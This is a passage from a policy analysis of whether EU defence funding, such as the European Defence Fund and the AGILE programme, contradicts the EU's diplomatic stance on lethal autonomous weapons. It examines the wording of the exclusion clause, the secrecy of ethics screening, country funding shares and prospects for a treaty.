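Some of the best-known EU projects on military autonomy began under two smaller programmes that the Fund replaced. OCEAN2020, led by the Italian company Leonardo, received about €35 million to connect uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles with naval ships for surveillance and interdiction. iMUGS, led by the Estonian robot maker Milrem Robotics, received about €30 million to develop a common architecture for uncrewed ground vehicles working alongside crewed ones. Neither project had to meet the clause, because the Regulation leaves older projects under their original rules.

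The Fund itself contributes about €75 million to EICACS, a project led by the French aircraft maker Dassault. The project is meant to set common standards so that crewed and uncrewed aircraft from different manufacturers can fight together.

Based on their stated purposes, all three would be eligible under the clause today. They develop vehicles, connections and standards, and none sets out to build a weapon that attacks people on its own. But armies could use much of the same technology in such a weapon. A ground robot that carries supplies can also carry a machine gun, and the clause would become relevant only if a project set out to arm the robot and let it decide when to fire.

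The Commission makes most awards in annual rounds. In April 2025 it selected 62 projects, worth about €910 million, from the previous year's calls. According to the Council of the EU, roughly a fifth of each year's commitments now goes to a scheme for newcomers to the defence industry, mainly small firms. Another initiative, BraveTech EU, supports repeated rounds of development and testing to meet needs Ukraine has identified.

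### The clause in AGILE and after 2027

The clause remains in AGILE, a €115 million programme for 2027 that gives small firms quick grants for new military technology. EU governments adopted the programme on 12 October 2026, after a deal with Parliament in July, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU launches €115m bid to fast-track defence innovation by smaller firms* (2026).

The rule on autonomous weapons might not have survived. The law firm Vinge's list of exclusions in the Commission's proposal includes products banned by international law but nothing on autonomous weapons. In May the governments' negotiating mandate, also published by the Council of the EU, added a rule on them, worded differently from the 2021 one. The July agreement returned to the 2021 wording, presumably because Parliament preferred it.

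| Text | Autonomous weapons it would exclude |
|---|---|
| Parliament's first amendment to the Fund | Those without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets |
| Fund Regulation, 2021 | Those without the possibility of meaningful human control over strikes against humans |
| Governments' mandate for AGILE, May 2026 | Those outside a responsible human chain of command, or that cannot comply with IHL |
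| AGILE as agreed, July 2026 | Same as the Fund Regulation |

The governments' version closely resembles the French position in Geneva. It would have applied regardless of the target, but a commander could have met its chain-of-command requirement by launching the vehicle-hunting swarm and taking responsibility for it, without controlling individual attacks. The 2021 wording requires more human control but covers fewer types of weapons.

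AGILE is also meant to be fast. The European Commission (2026) expects to support 20 to 30 projects and to award grants within four months. Under a recital in the agreed text, checks under the clause should not unduly burden applicants or delay the programme. The Commission may award a grant based on a firm's own declaration that it is eligible, but it must complete its evaluation before paying and end the agreement if the firm turns out to be ineligible.

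The Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund of €234.3 billion for 2028 to 2034, which would cover civilian industry as well as defence and repeal the current Regulation. EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)555* reproduces articles of the July 2025 proposal, and the clause appears in neither their general list of excluded activities nor their special eligibility conditions for defence. The general list does exclude activities that international law prohibits, so a future protocol on autonomous weapons could still affect funding. Annual work programmes could add restrictions, but the Commission could drop them without changing the law. Parliament and the governments can still add the clause to the new fund, as they did with AGILE after the Commission had left it out.

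## Does the funding contradict the diplomacy?

Few critics of the Fund explicitly accuse the EU of contradicting what it says in Geneva. They mostly object to the Fund's secrecy, the money that goes to large arms companies and the exports that may follow. *AI* (2026), by the European Left, a federation of left-wing parties, comes close to making the accusation. It finds a "serious contradiction" in European policy, but the contradiction it describes is that the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, exempts military systems.

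Some campaigners welcomed the exclusion clause when negotiators agreed on it in early 2019. The Greens/EFA's *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry* praised it as a ban on funding for "killer robots", and the Dutch peace organisation PAX called it an important step. Both described it more broadly than its wording allows.

Even so, the narrower criticisms could amount to a contradiction if the clause is weaker than the EU's position in the UN talks, if nobody can check how the Commission applies the clause, or if the funding gives governments a reason to resist strict rules.

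### Is the clause weaker than the diplomatic line?

In *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, an analysis for the French think tank IRIS, Santopinto (2024) argues that the clause permits too much because it requires human "control" rather than a human "decision". If a person had to decide on every attack, a company could not build a machine that could choose to kill. A requirement of control lets the company build one as long as a supervisor can step in, even if the supervisor stays passive. Santopinto also doubts that the exception for defensive countermeasures has a clear limit, since Russia has reportedly fired S-300 air-defence missiles at ground targets in Ukraine.

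Santopinto is right that the clause allows a weapon to have an autonomous mode, but he goes too far in concluding that nothing legally prevents the Commission from funding autonomous lethal weapons. A weapon that attacks people is ineligible if its supervisor can only watch, because watching is not meaningful control. Santopinto also found no sign that the EU had paid for such technology. No project had finished by the time of the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), so critics had no completed weapon to examine.

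| | Exclusion clause | EU's line in Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Projects seeking money from the Fund | LAWS in general, whoever develops or uses them |
| Target | Humans only | Any target |
| Strength of control | Meaningful human control must be possible | Humans must retain judgment and control appropriate to the context |
| Legal force | Binding on the Commission and applicants | None |

The Fund's clause on lethal autonomous weapons is looser on targets than the EU's diplomatic position, and it requires only that human control be possible. A drone with both a supervised and an unsupervised mode would probably qualify for funding. If an army then used only the unsupervised mode, the EU's diplomats could end up objecting to a function the EU had helped pay for.

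In other ways the clause is stricter. A project that fails it gets no money, whereas a government can ignore an EU statement in Geneva without breaking any law. Unlike "context-appropriate", "meaningful" also implies a minimum, however vague. According to Santopinto, the member states would have preferred "sufficient" control in the Regulation. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, had used that word in a 2020 statement to the GGE. Parliament could insist on "meaningful" because it co-writes the Fund's rules, but it has no vote on the EU's line in Geneva. Commentators often miss the difference. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, for instance, includes meaningful human control in the EU's shared position, although the EU's statements of 2024 and 2025 do not contain the phrase.

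The funding would contradict the diplomacy in substance if the Fund could pay for a weapon that the EU's diplomats reject. The best candidate is the swarm that hunts crewed vehicles, which the Fund could support if "strikes against humans" does not cover attacks on vehicles. The Commission could still reject the swarm in the ethics screening, where the questions about human control are broader than the clause. The gap in the text is therefore narrow, and its importance depends on how strictly the Commission screens.

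### Can anyone check the screening?

The European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), a group of peace organisations, has pressed this question hardest. The Centre Delàs, a peace research institute in Barcelona, published a report with ENAAT in which Brunet (2024) calls the applicants' self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" and the decisions extremely opaque.

Under one of the Fund's predecessors, the Commission's own checks on international law amounted to ticking boxes. In 2020 the Belgian group Vredesactie asked for the Commission's reviews of whether that programme's projects complied with international law. The Commission identified documents on 40 proposals and refused to release them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had her staff inspect a sample. They found only yes-or-no verdicts, which a project officer had marked with an X,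 and no reasons for the positive ones. In *Decision in case 1839/2020/OAM* (2021), the Ombudsman accepted the refusal because the proposals contained sensitive military details, and found no maladministration. But she considered the lack of a detailed assessment "a cause for some concern" and welcomed the ethics assessment planned for the new Fund.

ENAAT tried to find out whether the new procedure was better. In May 2024 it requested all documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects funded from the 2021 and 2022 calls, according to its paper *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*. Brunet writes that the Commission treated this as a request for four documents: a guide for applicants that was already public, two guidance notes on international humanitarian law and a description of its methodology. The Commission withheld the last three, saying their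 release would seriously undermine its decision-making. ENAAT appealed, citing the public interest in new weaponry, and on 1 August the Commission's Secretariat-General ordered their release. Brunet found little in them beyond lists of treaties and references. ENAAT had obtained general guidance but no review of any individual project.

In June 2023 Özlem Demirel, a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) from the Left group, asked whether the Commission had ever found a European Defence Fund project ethically unacceptable. Commissioner Thierry Breton answered ten months later that it had not rejected any proposal with a conditional ethics clearance, because the applicants had all met the conditions before signing their grants. He did not say whether any proposal had failed outright. He declined to name the ethics experts, whose names the Regulation keeps confidential. He also said the projects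 comply with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to review whether new weapons are lawful. Demirel had asked what steps the Commission takes to ensure this, but he listed none.

Breton also answered questions about six large projects, which together received €396.7 million, or 34% of the 2021 round. He said that in EPIIC, a €75 million project on fighter cockpits, pilots would always supervise all the crewed and uncrewed aircraft under their responsibility. Its grant agreement contains ethical conditions, and the Commission monitors whether the companies follow them. He also said that a project on armoured vehicles would not build new uncrewed vehicles, and that one on high-altitude airships and balloons did not plan to use AI. None of the answers describes an autonomous weapon. Brunet fairly objects that the answers are too vague to rule out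 autonomous functions in the naval and air projects. But the conditions on EPIIC show that the Commission does more than accept the applicants' own assessments.

The Ombudsman also looked into the outside experts who evaluate proposals and help with the ethics reviews. The European Commission told her that its conflict-of-interest rules were stricter for the Fund than for other EU programmes. Her *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts*, from December 2024, found that the Commission still relied largely on the experts' own declarations and did not systematically check their financial or family interests. Her staff read nine internal notes on experts who had reported a possible conflict. Only two notes addressed all the relevant questions, although in every case the Commission had removed the expert from at least the proposal concerned.

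The Commission then agreed to ask candidates about relatives with links to the defence industry and about their own investments in defence companies, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission improves conflict of interest measures for experts* (2025). It will also improve its software to search for links that experts have not declared. These changes should make the experts more independent, but do not show how they interpret "meaningful human control".

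Critics are therefore right about the opacity, but only partly right that everything rests on self-assessment. Neither criticism shows that the Commission has paid for a weapon the EU condemns in Geneva, though secrecy prevents the EU from proving that it has not. The Commission has good reasons to withhold weapon designs, but these would hardly stop it from publishing how many proposals raised concerns about autonomy and what kinds of conditions it imposed.

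### Does the money give governments a stake in weak rules?

In June 2018, before Parliament had obtained the clause, ENAAT's *The European Defence Fund will merely benefit the industry* (2018) warned that the Fund would trigger an arms race in autonomous weapons. The underlying argument about incentives is plausible. A company that has developed an autonomous function will want to sell it, and a government that has helped pay for it and plans to buy it will be slower to support a ban.

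The arms industry also helped to create the Fund. According to Brunet, the Commission based its proposal on the report of a 16-member advisory group that included six representatives of arms companies, among them Airbus, Leonardo, Indra and Saab. All four are now among the Fund's largest recipients. This is good evidence that the companies influenced the subsidy, but it does not show that they shaped anyone's position on LAWS.

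ENAAT's *Who profits from EU subsidies for the arms industry?* (2026) calculates that France, Italy, Germany and Spain received almost two thirds of the money in the Fund's first three years, and that no other country received more than 5%. Leonardo, Thales and Airbus received almost a quarter, including money that went to firms they partly own. Science|Business puts their share at 21%, with Thales receiving the most, €121 million for its part in 70 projects.

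CSDS (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels research centre, counts the projects each country led in 2025. The table shows these figures alongside what some governments have done in Geneva.

| Country | EDF projects led in 2025 | Joined Brazil's call for negotiations | Proposed a binding protocol in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 18 | Yes | No |
| Spain | 10 | Yes | No |
| Italy | 9 | Yes | No |
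| Germany | 4 | Yes | No |
| Estonia | 2 | No | No |
| Austria | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Poland | 0 | No | No |

The argument about incentives fits France and Austria but not Poland. France leads the most projects and is less demanding than Austria, which leads none, but Poland also leads none and is more reluctant than France. The four largest recipients all want negotiations, while the governments that have not joined Brazil's call each receive 5% of the money or less. Austria is also involved in the Fund through the Austrian Institute of Technology, one of its most frequent participants.

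The shares also have simpler explanations. France, Germany, Italy and Spain are the four most populous EU members, with nearly 60% of the EU's population. They also have most of the EU's big arms companies. EPRS (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists Airbus, Leonardo, Thales, Rheinmetall, Naval Group and Saab among the world's largest defence firms. All of these except Saab and the multinational Airbus are based in those four countries.

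The order of events also counts against the argument. France and Austria had taken their opposing positions by 2018, years before the Fund made its first grants. Since then France has received more of the money than most members and has moved closer to Austria. The sums are also modest. According to the Commission's interim evaluation, transfers to other programmes, including those for satellites and ammunition, have reduced the Fund to €7.3 billion, or about €1 billion a year for all members together. National arms programmes give governments a far larger stake in the rules. The incentive may well exist, but national shares of EDF money cannot show that it has changed any government's diplomacy.

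### Could the clause serve as a model for a treaty?

Turek sees the clause as an opportunity for the diplomats. She describes the Regulation as the first legally binding act at international level that deals explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Some EU governments had opposed "meaningful human control" in international talks, or had argued that special rules for weapons aimed at people were unnecessary or unworkable. In the Regulation, they accepted both the concept and such rules. Turek also considers the Regulation's structure very close to the two-tier approach, since it excludes one category of weapons and allows other projects under legal and ethical conditions. A treaty could build on that, though she adds that the Regulation's wording "should not be seen as an end point" because it leaves out other dangers of weapons that target people.

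A government may accept limits on a shared budget that it would refuse for its own forces. A country that cannot get EU money for a weapon can still develop it at its own expense, but a treaty would forbid that. The clause is therefore better evidence that governments can write the phrase into law than that they would accept a ban. It is also hard to show that the phrase works as a legal test while the Commission keeps its decisions secret.

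The wording has lasted, at least in Brussels. Santopinto notes that two 2023 laws, one on ammunition production and one on joint arms purchases, contain similar exclusions. When governments tried to replace the test in the AGILE programme in 2026, they had to give way.

Santopinto is more sceptical about what a treaty with this wording would achieve. He expects that manufacturers would still build weapons capable of killing autonomously and add a means of supervision, so the real restriction would fall on the soldiers who use them. He underrates how much a requirement of human control would constrain a weapon's design. For a person to control it, a weapon needs a reliable link, a usable picture of the target and enough delay for the person to react, and some weapons would lose much of their military value if they had to wait. But he is right that the wording would leave the autonomous function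 legal. A treaty meant to eliminate that function would have to require a human decision before each attack.

### Is there anything to contradict?

The EU's two-tier approach would have states regulate most autonomous weapons rather than ban them all. This assumes that the regulated weapons will be developed, so the EU can fund that work without contradicting its position. The law firm CMS describes the policy as funding defence innovation, but not weapons that remove people from life-and-death targeting decisions. An interceptor that shoots down drones automatically fits both the fund's clause on autonomous weapons and the EU's diplomatic position, provided that people decide where and when to switch it on.

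This defence works, but partly because the EU has not said which weapons belong in the prohibited tier, which makes its position hard to contradict. Santopinto, a critic, similarly thinks the terms used in the funding rules and the wider European debate are too ambiguous to restrain industry much. If he is right, the EU's diplomacy and spending are consistent because both are permissive, and a campaigner who wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people has reason to oppose both.

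Turek notes that in 2022 Parliament called for negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, which goes beyond anything the EU has requested in Geneva. But Parliament's resolutions are not entirely clear. Santopinto points out that under a 2021 text, human operators must always make the decision to select and attack a target, but LAWS are also considered lawful as a last resort if they are kept under strict human control.

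Russia's war against Ukraine has made it easier to defend spending on military autonomy. Dell'Omodarme (2026), in *Defense*, reports that the Fund's latest round, worth €1.07 billion, focuses on drones, AI and anti-missile systems and is meant to bring the EU closer to Ukraine's arms industry. The factsheet *EDF 2025 Call Results* cites Russia's aggression to justify the Fund and lists Ukrainian organisations among the participants. Parliament gave the same reason for AGILE in *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026), and in October it approved the programme by 536 votes to 101, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). Since AGILE contains the exclusion clause, most MEPs evidently see no conflict between funding new weapons quickly and refusing to fund those beyond human control.

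The war makes the clause harder to apply, because jamming gives armies a reason to want drones that can complete an attack without their operators. The war does not affect whether the two policies are logically compatible.
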